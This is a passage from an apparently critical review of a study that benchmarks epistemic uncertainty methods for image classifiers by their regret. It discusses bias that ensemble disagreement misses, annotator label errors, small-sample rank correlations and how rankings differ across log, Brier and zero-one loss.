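A further analysis on CIFAR-10 explains why active learning and the regret test rank methods so differently. It compares 31 ways of choosing labels for the same kind of network. Under log loss, choices that gave higher accuracy also tended to leave less regret on average (a correlation of 0.76), but accuracy had little relation to how well an MC dropout score ranked the remaining regret (0.17). A method can therefore do well in active learning by reducing regret, even if its scores are poor at locating the regret that remains, which is what the regret test measures.

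### Bias that disagreement cannot show

A synthetic process with known true probabilities can also provide a reference for regret, without repeated labels. In *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) draw many training sets from such a process and retrain the model on each one. Comparing the resulting models with each other shows how much their predictions vary, and comparing them with the true probabilities shows how far off they are on average.

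Suppose the true value at some input is 7, and two models trained on different samples predict 3 and 5. Their squared errors are 16 and 4, so the average regret is 10. The average prediction is 4, which is 3 below the true value, so the squared bias is 9. The remaining 1 is the variance between the models. An ensemble that measured this variance perfectly would give an epistemic uncertainty of 1, while the avoidable error is 10.

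According to Paplhám and colleagues, Jiménez and colleagues found that second-order methods, which represent uncertainty as a distribution over predictions, capture only part of the variance between trained models and none of the bias. One likely reason for the missing variance is that the members of a deep ensemble usually train on the same data, so their disagreement reflects their random starting points but not the random choice of training examples.

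Regret measured from repeated labels includes the network's bias. A method could therefore score low on the regret test because it estimates the variation badly, or because the network's errors are mostly bias even though the method estimates the variation well. The synthetic approach can separate these cases, but it can't show how large the bias and the variation are on real photographs.

### Whether the labels give the right answer

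Hofman and colleagues call the distribution of labels a "reasonable proxy" for the true probabilities. They treat labelling as part of how the data arise and leave aside the labellers' own uncertainty.

This is harder to accept where the image has a right answer that people can get wrong. A plankton specimen belongs to one species whatever the annotators say. If 20 of 50 annotators name the wrong species and a model gives the right one 0.99, the model's measured regret is about 1.2 nats, ten times that of the cat photograph above, even though the model did better than the annotators. The objection is much weaker for APPA-REAL, where the task is to predict how old people think someone looks.

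Measured regret also includes errors that more data might never remove, such as those of a network that is too small to represent the true pattern or that trained badly. Paplhám and colleagues acknowledge this and call the quantity "operational epistemic uncertainty". In their CIFAR-10 experiments, average regret fell from 2.19 nats with 2,000 randomly chosen labels to 0.59 with 10,000, and it was 0.34 for a network trained on 45,000 labels with a different recipe. Most of the regret with few labels therefore came from a lack of data, but the experiments can't show how much of the remaining 0.34 nats more data would remove.

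Scarce data also limit the conclusions. With fourteen methods, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.53 to differ reliably from zero. By the usual approximation, a measured value of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.65. The low correlation between separation and the regret test recurs on several datasets, which makes it more convincing, but it ranges from −0.05 to 0.52 on the five stable DCIC datasets. Each dataset also has only one network design.

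### Regret as the standard for the other tests

The study adopts one definition of epistemic uncertainty and compares the other tests with it. Franc and Paplham, who proposed the regret rule in 2025, are two of its four authors. Correlation is symmetric, so a low correlation between regret and dataset separation counts equally against either test. Separation and active learning also agreed poorly, with correlations of about 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and −0.21 on DCIC. Someone who thinks epistemic uncertainty means unfamiliarity could accept all these results and conclude that the regret test measures something else.

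The reasons for preferring regret have to come from elsewhere. Under log loss, mutual information estimates regret for a Bayesian predictor. Regret also falls as a network gets more data, and it is directly useful when a better-informed expert can take over a prediction. I find these reasons persuasive for scores such as mutual information, which are meant to estimate regret, but less so for a score like DDU's, which measures how unusual an input's features are.

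Regret doesn't give a single ranking of the methods either. On CIFAR-10H, the correlations between the rankings by regret under log loss, Brier loss and zero-one loss were only 0.25 to 0.44. These are no better than the correlations between the ranking by dataset separation and the rankings by regret under Brier and zero-one loss, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.53. The evidential network ranked first of the fourteen methods under log loss but thirteenth under Brier loss.
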